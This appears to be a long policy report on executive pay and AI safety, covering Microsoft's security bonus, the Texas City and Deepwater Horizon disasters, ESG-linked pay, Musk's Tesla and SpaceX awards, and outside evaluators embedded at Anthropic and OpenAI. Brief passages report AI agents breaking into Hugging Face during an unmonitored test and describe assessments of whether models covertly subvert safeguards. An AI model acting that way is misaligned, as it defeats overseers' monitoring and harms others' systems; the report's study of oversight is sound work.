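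### Who decides the security score

The independent directors score Nadella, and the board's compensation committee scores the other executives. For Nadella, the directors also consider his self-evaluation for the year and the views of the senior executives who work for him. They work from a list of factors, such as how well the company finds and reduces security risks, how fast it responds to attacks, and whether customers trust it, but they don't use a formula to turn these into a score.

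To justify the 140%, Microsoft cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in all six areas of its security programme, a new partnership with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural American hospitals. Most of these are efforts rather than results, and helping hospitals does little to protect Microsoft's own email service. The explanation did not include the number of breaches, how long Microsoft took to fix flaws, or an outside auditor's opinion. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have offered such an opinion, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, midway through the first year in which security counted toward pay.

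Nadella's three non-financial scores averaged 151.67% in fiscal 2025, the same as the year before, when security had no score of its own and the government had just published its criticism. This may be a coincidence, since the categories changed, but there is no sign that the new security category made the directors stricter.

An annual score can also miss security flaws that come to light after the year ends. In July 2025, a few weeks after the scored year ended, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete. Engineers may have written the faulty code years earlier, under executives who have already received their bonuses.

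### How much money depends on it

Nadella's target pay for fiscal 2025 was $60 million: a salary of $2.5 million, the $7.5 million cash bonus and $50 million in stock. The security part of the bonus was worth $750,000 at target, or 1.25% of his total target pay. A score of zero would have cost him that $750,000, and a perfect score would have doubled it.

His stock award depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business and on how Microsoft's shares performed against the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It did not depend on security. If Microsoft's shareholder return rose from the 60th percentile of the index to the 70th, he would receive a quarter more shares. On a $50 million award, that is worth $12.5 million, more than eight times the largest possible payment for security. In the multitask model, a chief executive who cared only about money would give security very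 little attention under these terms.

The bonus may still have some effect, because pay is not the only reason executives care about a score. The annual rating also requires directors to ask about security. Microsoft also made security a factor in rewards throughout the company. An engineer deciding whether to fix a flaw or finish a feature may respond more to that than Nadella does to $750,000.

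A board that wanted a stricter security bonus could base part of the score on the share of staff accounts that use strong authentication, the time engineers take to repair serious flaws, or the results of hired hackers' attempts to break in. An auditor could verify each of these. AI safety has fewer such measures because nobody has a complete list of what a dangerous model might do. Microsoft mentioned responsible AI in its notes on the performance of Nadella and two other executives, but gave it no separate weight.

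### What injury rates missed at Texas City and Transocean

Oil companies have paid safety bonuses for much longer, usually on the basis of a rate that American regulators define:

injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the number of injuries per hundred workers. It can be verified and compared between sites, and a large company has enough injuries for it to be fairly stable from year to year. But it counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches, and it leaves out dangerous events in which nobody gets hurt.

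BP's refinery at Texas City had a low and improving injury rate in 2004. This rate was the only measure of safety in the staff bonus plan. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured about 180.

Two inquiries criticised BP's reliance on injury rates. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP's low rate did not give a true picture of the danger. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most workplace injuries come from falls, tools and vehicles, while explosions come from worn equipment, faulty instruments and badly run plant start-ups,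 so a company can have few injuries and still be at high risk of an explosion.

The Chemical Safety Board also found that the same stack had released flammable material several times in earlier years, but the material had not ignited. A bonus that depended on investigating and repairing the causes of those releases would have directed managers to the right hazard. In 2010 the oil industry adopted a standard for counting leaks, failed safety devices and overdue inspections, in addition to injuries.

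The drilling contractor Transocean used a more sophisticated formula, but it still failed. Safety made up a quarter of its executives' annual bonus for 2010, measured by the injury rate and by staff scores of how much harm each incident could have done. On 20 April that year, a well that Transocean's rig *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling for BP blew out. Eleven workers died, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to celebrate the rig's seven years without a serious injury.

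In its proxy statement the next spring, Transocean called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our company's history", based on its two safety measures. This is possible because an injury rate counts a death as one case, like any other injury. If a company's staff work 40 million hours in a year and suffer 150 recordable injuries, its injury rate is 0.75. Eleven deaths would raise the rate only to about 0.81, and preventing a dozen minor injuries would bring it back below 0.75.

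Transocean's directors could see that the formula had given an absurd result. They set the score for potential severity to zero but left the injury-rate score unchanged, so the executives received about two-thirds of their target safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money, about $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

| Bonus plan | How it measured safety | The hazard it missed |
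|---|---|---|
| BP's Texas City refinery, before the explosion | Injury rate | A large release of flammable liquid |
| Transocean, 2010 | Injury rate, and the potential severity of each incident | Losing control of a well |
| Microsoft, since fiscal 2025 | Directors' judgement of executives' work on cybersecurity | A dangerous model that nobody has stolen or hacked |

At an AI developer, the closest equivalent of an injury rate is the share of chatbot conversations that contain a harmful answer. This number is stable and easy to audit, and lowering it does some good. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not talking to customers, so a bonus based on this number could have paid out in full that month. The equivalent of the releases from the stack at Texas City would be the messages that OpenAI's staff saw agents posting in May, and the server crash on 5 July.

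A bonus for having few warning signs would give managers a reason not to record them. Paying for the share of reported problems that engineers investigate and fix within a month would avoid this, since a manager with no reports would earn nothing. It would also tempt managers to report trivial problems that are easy to fix, but this temptation would be smaller.

### Studies of pay tied to social and environmental goals

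Transocean and Texas City are both disasters, and safety bonuses that work rarely become case studies. Larger studies cover bonuses tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals in general, including carbon emissions, workplace diversity and injury rates.

The largest study, *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023) by Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach, Gaizka Ormazabal and Stefan Reichelstein, covered more than 4,000 listed companies in 21 countries. The share of companies that tied executives' pay to ESG goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies were more likely to do this in industries with a large environmental impact and where big institutional investors had pressed for it. Afterwards, they tended to do better on ESG outcomes such as carbon emissions, but not financially.

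An earlier study by Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) covered companies in the S&P 500 between 2004 and 2013, when the share with such goals rose from 12% to 37%. It also found lower emissions after companies adopted the goals but, unlike the study by Cohen and colleagues, it found that the companies became more valuable.

Neither result shows that the pay caused the improvement. Both studies compared companies before and after they adopted the goals and allowed for other differences between them, but the companies chose whether and when to adopt. A power company that has already decided to close its coal plants can safely promise its managers a bonus for lower emissions. That company would show the pattern the studies found even if the bonus changed nothing. An experiment would assign the bonuses at random, but large companies are unlikely to agree to that.

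*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, examines the proxy statements of the S&P 100 companies to see whether an outsider could tell if the ESG part of executive pay was a real incentive. About half of the companies tied some pay to ESG goals. Where Bebchuk and Tallarita could work out the weight of those goals, it was mostly between 1.5% and 3% of the chief executive's pay, slightly more than Microsoft gives to security. In almost every case, the company disclosed too little for an outsider to judge whether the executive had earned the money.

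They also raised the multitask problem. A company affects employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours in many ways, and a bonus usually covers only one or two of these effects. This part of their case is theoretical, since they did not measure what happened to the goals that companies left out. Texas City is consistent with the argument, although BP might have neglected its equipment even without a safety bonus.

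Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett checked how often executives miss ESG targets. Among S&P 500 companies that disclosed their results in 2023 proxy statements, about 2% missed all of their ESG targets, while 22% missed all of their financial targets. Boards probably set easier ESG targets or judged the results more generously, though executives may instead have worked harder on them.

Together, the studies give some reason to think that pay can affect an outcome that is measurable and that the company already wants to improve. Carbon emissions, for example, are measured in tonnes, and an auditor can check them. None of the studies covers a goal as hard to measure as preventing an AI catastrophe, and the findings on easy targets suggest that a board would probably set an easy target for such a goal.

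### What companies pay for when they pay for AI

Few companies mention AI in their executives' bonus plans, and those that do mostly reward using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements that American companies filed in 2026. Only 58 companies included AI anywhere in executives' incentives. About seven had an explicit AI measure, while the others included AI in a broader goal or in a judgement of an executive's performance. By August the count had risen to 65, or 2.6%, according to Pearl Meyer's *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026).

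Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives examples from 2025 of pay tied to AI goals. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term stock award on finding and introducing AI tools to make its staff more productive. Juniper Networks, a networking equipment maker, tied 10% of its annual bonus to a goal to "win the AI opportunity". Recursion, a drug company, based about a sixth of its bonus on leading the use of data and AI in drug research.

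Two companies chose to replace social goals with AI goals. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with ones based on its executives' knowledge and use of AI. An industrial company that Haggerty does not name replaced an ESG component with an AI adoption target worth about 5% of the bonus.

In the plan that comes closest to covering safety, a company gave an executive the personal goal of setting guidelines for the use of AI and managing its risks. That company uses AI but does not build it. Pearl Meyer suggests that developers of the most advanced models might base pay on technical progress, the performance of their platforms or the retention of key staff, but does not list safety.

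No frontier developer is known to disclose executive pay that depends on AI safety. Microsoft's cybersecurity bonus comes closest. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe stock and options for its executives but no safety condition, and Elon Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX depend on market value and operating targets. OpenAI is private and does not have to publish how it pays its executives. It could have a safety bonus, but outsiders would not be reassured by one they did not know about.

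There is a reasonable case against tying managers' pay to an AI safety target. Haggerty warns that a target for adopting AI can reward a company for installing tools that nobody uses. A safety target could similarly reward tests that find nothing, and a developer that had paid its managers for passing them would be less willing to admit that the tests were poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports this caution, but it implies that incentives should be weak for everything, whereas developers combine no incentive for safety with very strong ones for growth.

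After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, made safety the only basis for staff bonuses for one quarter, the last of 2010. This temporarily removed the competing reward for output, as the multitask model recommends.

### Leaving the decision to the board

Directors who do not trust a metric can decide a bonus by judging the year in hindsight, which lets them take account of things nobody foresaw, including a disaster that the formula missed. Transocean's directors had used this power to cancel executives' bonuses for 2009, after four workers died that year. A year later, after eleven deaths in one night, they paid part of the safety bonus. Executives would have had trouble predicting from these two decisions what would happen after the next accident.

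Directors also have to judge people they work with and, often, decisions they approved themselves. Microsoft's directors reduced Nadella's 2024 bonus only after he asked them to, and they publicly praised his leadership when they did. A chief executive who had not asked would probably have received the full $10.66 million. Discretion would be more credible if the directors deciding the bonus for a release had played no part in that release and had to publish their reasons.

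### Long vesting

A second alternative is to pay executives in shares they cannot sell for many years. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) reports that this is becoming more acceptable to investors. Until November 2025, the proxy adviser ISS expected at least half of an executive's stock to depend on performance targets. It now looks favourably on shares that vest over five years or more. Amazon has long paid its executives mainly this way.

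Norges Bank Investment Management, the Norwegian fund that also publishes expectations on responsible AI, has argued for years that executives should hold shares for the long term. It objects that performance targets are often too complex, that boards adjust them partway through, and that executives may leave when they expect to miss their targets. All three objections would apply more strongly to a safety target, which a board would have to revise every time a new model made the old tests obsolete.

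Shares that vest slowly discourage executives from taking a risk that will damage the company in year three to earn a bonus in year one. But they only give executives a reason to care about the share price, which may barely respond to a safety failure. In its 2024 fiscal year, Microsoft disclosed the Exchange Online breach and the government criticized the company. Microsoft reported that shareholders earned 32% that year, so an executive paid entirely in long-held stock would have done very well.

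### Deferred pay

A company can also hold back a cash bonus and cancel it if serious harm is discovered. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, but shortened the period in 2025. Waiting helps because a rare disaster may take years to happen. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that care reduces the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and that a manager loses a $10 million bonus if one occurs before the payment date.

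| Wait | Chance of payment with care | Chance of payment without care | What care is worth to the manager | The same, discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.0% | 98.0% | $100,000 | $91,000 |
| 5 years | 95.1% | 90.4% | $470,000 | $290,000 |
| 10 years | 90.4% | 81.7% | $870,000 | $340,000 |

Holding back a manager's bonus for five years instead of one roughly triples the incentive to be careful, even after discounting. Holding it back for ten years adds little more, because the manager values such distant money much less. Even with the longer delay, a $10 million bonus creates an incentive worth only a few hundred thousand dollars, while the founders of AI companies hold stock worth billions. To have much effect on founders, deferral would have to apply to their shares. The company would also need to trace the harm to a decision the manager made, possibly several models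 earlier.

### Clawbacks

Clawing back pay is harder than withholding it, because the executive may have spent it, paid tax on it or hired a lawyer. Still, in April 2017 the board of Wells Fargo took back $75 million from two former executives after staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. By then the bank had paid fines and its chief executive had resigned, so the directors did not have to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

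Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that depended on financial results the company later had to correct, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule works because a correction of the accounts is public and involves a definite amount. Microsoft also allows recovery for misconduct. Neither trigger would cover executives who correctly reported the company's revenue, broke no rule and released a model that turned out to be dangerous.

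A developer could claw back pay for conduct that a court can establish. An executive could lose a year's bonus and stock for skipping a test in the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow, or for giving false results to directors, regulators or outside evaluators. The clawback would not apply to an executive who ran every promised test and misjudged the results, but it would make concealment expensive. The same kind of threat can also protect concealment, as in OpenAI's exit agreements, which put former employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

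## Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla's directors tied the 2025 award for their chief executive, Elon Musk, to numbers, most of which an outsider could check, whereas Microsoft's directors judge their executives' work on security without a formula. Musk's award would be worth about $1 trillion if he met every target. Three of its four product targets concern AI: self-driving software, driverless taxis and robots.

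### What Tesla pays for

The agreement in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) splits 423.7 million shares into twelve equal tranches, which Musk has ten years to earn. He earns the first only if Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion. Each of the next nine requires another $500 billion, and the last two require $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. The value must average at least the target over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price is not enough. Musk must also meet one operational goal for the first tranche, two for the second, and so on, up to all twelve for the last.

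| Operational goal | What counts | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | Every Tesla delivered since the first one | Cars sold before the award also count |
| 10 million subscriptions to self-driving software | Paid subscriptions, averaged over three months | There is no minimum price, and one user with two subscriptions counts twice |
| 1 million robots | Any mobile product that uses AI, except vehicles | The robots need not be humanoid |
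| 1 million robotaxis | Cars carrying passengers without a human driver, averaged over three months | There is no minimum number of trips |
| Eight profit targets, from $50 billion to $400 billion a year (the last of these three times) | Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items | The measure ignores the cost of paying staff in shares, including this award |

Musk profits only from growth above $334.09 a share, the price on the day of the grant. At a market value of $2 trillion, the first tranche would be worth about $20 billion, of which he would keep roughly $8 billion. The shares vest no sooner than seven and a half years after the grant, and he normally has to stay at Tesla as a senior executive until then.

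Because any of the twelve goals can count toward a tranche, Musk could earn ten tranches without Tesla delivering a robot or running a robotaxi. He could earn four, worth about $93 billion, without Tesla meeting any profit target, if investors valued the company at $3.5 trillion.

Tesla's lawyers closed one obvious loophole by excluding free trials from the subscription count. Tesla could still reach 10 million subscriptions sooner by cutting the price to a dollar a month, but that would make the profit targets harder to meet. A million robot lawnmowers might also satisfy the definition of robots, but the directors with no personal interest in the award have the final say on such questions and would probably reject them.

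These directors can also excuse missed goals. From September 2028, Musk can earn a tranche on market value alone if something outside Tesla's control has seriously hurt its chances of meeting one of the three AI goals. The agreement's examples include wars, pandemics, and laws or enforcement policies that restrict self-driving software, robots or robotaxis. Under the clause's literal wording, one such event could excuse missed profit targets too, although the heading mentions only the new products.

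### Nothing for safety

No target or deduction in the award concerns safety. Tesla's summary for shareholders describes a clawback only for cases where the company has to correct its accounts. The board may adopt a broader policy, but the policy can't single Musk out unless the law requires it. Musk would lose unvested shares if the board dismissed him for wilful gross neglect or misconduct that harmed Tesla, but not if he had reasonably believed he was acting in its interests. A chief executive who put robotaxis on the road too early, sincerely expecting them to save lives, would probably keep his shares.

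Some terms could reward haste. A car with a human driver on board does not count as a robotaxi, so keeping safety drivers for another year would delay the goal. If Tesla removed them sooner and crashes led a regulator to ban the cars, the directors might have to decide whether the ban was outside Tesla's control. If they decided it was, Musk would no longer need to meet the robotaxi goal, provided Tesla's market value stayed high enough. Accidents would still cost him money through lawsuits, lost sales and a lower share price.

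The board could have included safety in the award, because road safety is much easier to measure than the safety of a chatbot or a research model. If a million robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day for three months, they would cover about 9 billion miles. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would be involved in about 110 deaths. A fleet half as dangerous would be involved in about 55, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Tesla could have counted robotaxis toward the goal only while their rate of serious crashes stayed below that of human drivers on similar roads. The board chose not to measure safety, although the multitask model predicts that effort will go to whatever a contract measures.

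### The board's case and the vote

Tesla's board argued mainly that the company needed to keep Musk. Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, recounts that he wanted about 25% of the votes and hinted that he might leave. In a letter to shareholders that October, Tesla (2025) presented the vote on his new award as a decision about whether he would stay. Robyn Denholm, the board's chair, said in a Tesla video that he "is motivated by audacious goals". Musk also had a grievance over pay, because a Delaware judge had cancelled his 2018 award, worth up to $55.8 billion, in January 2024. The state's Supreme Court did not restore it until December 2025, after that vote.

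Musk's own argument for the award was about control. According to Reuters' *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*, he asked on an earnings call whether he could "just be ousted at some point in the future" after building an "enormous robot army". Each tranche he earns brings votes as well as money, and all twelve would give him about 29% of the votes. His argument is partly about safety, since shareholders could replace a founder who restrained the robots with someone who wouldn't. But it assumes that Musk's judgement about robots is better than the shareholders', and the award pays him for delivering a million robots.

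Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) recommended voting against the award as "excessively dilutive", because the new shares would shrink other shareholders' stakes. A group of investors objected that the award left the directors so much discretion that shareholders could not count on impartial treatment. Glass Lewis lists product safety among the issues that matter financially to Tesla, but its stated objection was dilution.

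The Irish Times' *Musk's trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (2026) describes a study of 1.24 million stock awards to insiders between 1996 and 2022. Companies that made very large grants like Tesla's did 15% to 30% worse than comparable companies over the following years. The grants may not have caused this, because boards may be most generous after a run of success that was unlikely to last.

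Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with about 77% of the vote. Even if Musk voted his whole stake in favour, which Glass Lewis put at 15.3%, about 71% of the other votes also supported the award. At the same meeting, a proposal to study linking executives' pay to sustainability won less than 9% of the vote. Glass Lewis opposed both proposals.

Shareholders also voted about three to one against repealing Tesla's rule that only holders of at least 3% of its stock can sue on the company's behalf. At a market value of $1.6 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $48 billion, so very few shareholders could sue this way if the directors excused a missed goal too generously.

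### SpaceX gave Musk the votes first

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI developer, xAI, in early 2026 and listed its shares that summer. In January its board had granted him one billion shares with ten votes each, according to Fortune (2026). They vest in 15 parts as the company's market value rises to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A second award depends on market value and on data centres in space that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Reuters notes that Musk would earn none of the shares even if he more than tripled SpaceX's value and settled 500,000 people on Mars.

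A goal that remote probably has little effect on what Musk does this year, and his existing stake matters more. Fortune (2026) valued the stake at roughly $700 billion at the price expected for the listing, so a 10% rise in the shares would make him about $70 billion richer, regardless of any progress toward Mars.

The awards' one immediate effect was that Musk could vote his new SpaceX shares at once, whereas he can vote his new Tesla shares as he likes only after he earns them. The SpaceX prospectus put his share of the votes at 85.1%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He held 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each (investingLive, 2026). The Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, according to a draft of the prospectus, SpaceX's *DRS/A #1*, and Musk has enough votes to decide the other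 seats too. His share of the votes is more than 30 percentage points above the 50% threshold for an ordinary vote, a wider margin than Meta's founder has.

Some specialists in executive pay doubted that the targets were the package's main purpose. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, told Reuters that the package distracted from "the real story, which is complete control". Matthew Bloomfield of the Wharton School called it "just a marketing document". Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who testified for Tesla in defence of the 2018 award, took the targets more seriously and thought Musk would not want an easy payday. But four of the experts Reuters consulted said the board could probably rewrite the plan however it wanted, and Musk can replace the board.

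None of the reported conditions concerns the safety of xAI's models. The data-centre goal rewards only the amount of computing, and more computing generally makes it possible to train more capable models. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could in principle outvote the founders over a dangerous model. SpaceX has no comparable body, so the main internal restraint is Musk's own concern about AI.

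xAI once had a weak legal restraint as well. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up this status, as CNBC reported from state records in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission.

The change probably made little difference to xAI's decisions, because Musk controlled the company and directors can easily satisfy such a duty. But it shows that the status offers little protection when the controlling owner no longer wants it. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had never been a charity, so it did not have to negotiate the change with attorneys general. The public learned of the change more than a year later.

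### A takeover of Tesla

Musk may be able to collect part of the Tesla award without meeting any operational goal. If another company acquires Tesla, the twelve operational goals no longer apply and the award depends only on Tesla's market value, based on the deal price or the last share price before the deal, whichever is higher. Tesla said this aligns Musk's interests with those of other shareholders when an offer arrives. A chief executive who would lose a huge award in a takeover might well fight a good offer. The argument is weaker if the buyer is SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

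The study that The Irish Times describes estimated what the clause could be worth. If Tesla's share price and earnings grew by 12% a year for ten years, the company would just miss its first profit target, and Musk would earn one tranche for vehicle deliveries, worth about $8 billion. In a takeover he would receive $448 billion to $545 billion at a typical premium, and up to $707 billion, 88 times the value of that tranche, at a 50% premium. That multiple is probably too high, because $8 billion matches the value of one tranche when Tesla first reaches a market value of $2 trillion. After ten years of 12% growth from the price on the grant date, the same tranche would have gained about $25 billion, though the takeover would still pay many times more.

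The clause would be much less useful to Musk at Tesla's early November 2026 value of about $1.6 trillion. SpaceX would have to value Tesla at $2 trillion for him to earn even the first tranche. Suppose SpaceX paid the extra $400 billion in cash and Tesla was worth only its market value. Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX, so he would bear almost $200 billion of the cost. He would get back about $80 billion through his Tesla shares and $8 billion from the award, leaving him more than $100 billion worse off.

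Musk would gain most from the takeover clause if Tesla's share price rose far while its products fell behind. At a market value of $4 trillion with only the vehicle goal met, he would have one tranche, worth about $28 billion after the deduction. A takeover at that price would give him five tranches, worth about $141 billion.

A merger would also give Musk control of Tesla, where he has just under 20% of the votes. Reuters cites a Barclays estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla at current valuations, he would own about 37% of the combined company and hold 56% of its votes. That is more voting power than the full Tesla award could give him, and it would not depend on Tesla building any robots.

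Tesla and SpaceX have both formed special committees to consider a merger, but by November they had not agreed on any terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*. SpaceX's shareholders could do little to stop a merger. Mint's *See how a Tesla-SpaceX merger gives Musk a shortcut* notes that Texas law largely protects the company from lawsuits by anyone who owns less than 3% of it. Tesla's shareholders have more leverage. Musk has said that holders of a majority of all Tesla's shares would have to approve the merger, so not voting would have the same effect as voting no. If they approved it, they would give up their power to remove him.

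## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Tesla's shareholders can read accounts checked by an outside auditor before they vote on a merger. Nobody has audited AI developers' safety statements in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI moved a little closer to such audits in October and November 2026 by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access inside the company, close to an employee's. The evaluators have monitoring rights but no control rights, so they can examine a model and publish their findings but cannot stop its training or release.

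### What the two companies granted

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR had company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. The six may not share what they learn, even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

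Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic still has that control over some evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

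OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

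| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed questions about particular models, tests or training runs |
| Talking to staff | Staff may treat the evaluators as colleagues | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
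| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI may also ask its assessors to delay publication. No American law requires either company to keep evaluators on its premises, so each can end the access by not renewing its agreement. OpenAI has promised independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the accord lets it choose other assessors.

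In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without OpenAI's approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

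Apollo has committed to testing specific claims, such as that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. Narrow questions like this are easier to answer in four months than broad ones, but they are a poor way to find problems that nobody suspected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test that OpenAI had not connected to its monitoring system, and an assessor with access to a single training run would probably not have found them. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

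### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its most important findings about Anthropic on 5 November, but they came from an earlier agreement. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff used interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

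The main evidence was an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

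Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as usual. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, if AI did half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 54% of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

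METR's own estimate could also be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders with only the public models would have had even less evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

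Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

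This argument is reasonable, since METR's concern was that progress might become dangerously fast. It is a stronger reason to withhold training methods than to withhold measurements of the speed-up, though the two may be hard to separate. The argument also fits Anthropic's commercial interest, and only METR and the company know how often the two would have led to different decisions.

A company with broad rights to redact may remove a lot or nothing. Anthropic could redact anything in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or veto the whole review, and it did neither. For the November study, it could redact any non-public information, and it removed a great deal. The embedded team's written terms restrict redaction more, but if the agreed categories include training methods and computing power, Anthropic could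 remove much of the same evidence from the team's reports.

### A threshold met on expectation

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the acceleration in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report for that month. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

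In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

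The factor of two mattered because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the July 2026 wording, as summarised in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company said in its draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

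On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The listing followed nine days later.

It makes sense to let a warning depend on expectation, because a company that waits until it has measured a dangerous speed-up may have too little time to prepare. But because Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expectation, it also did not have to say whether its existing models had crossed it, and if so when. Saying they had crossed it in July would have contradicted the public risk report.

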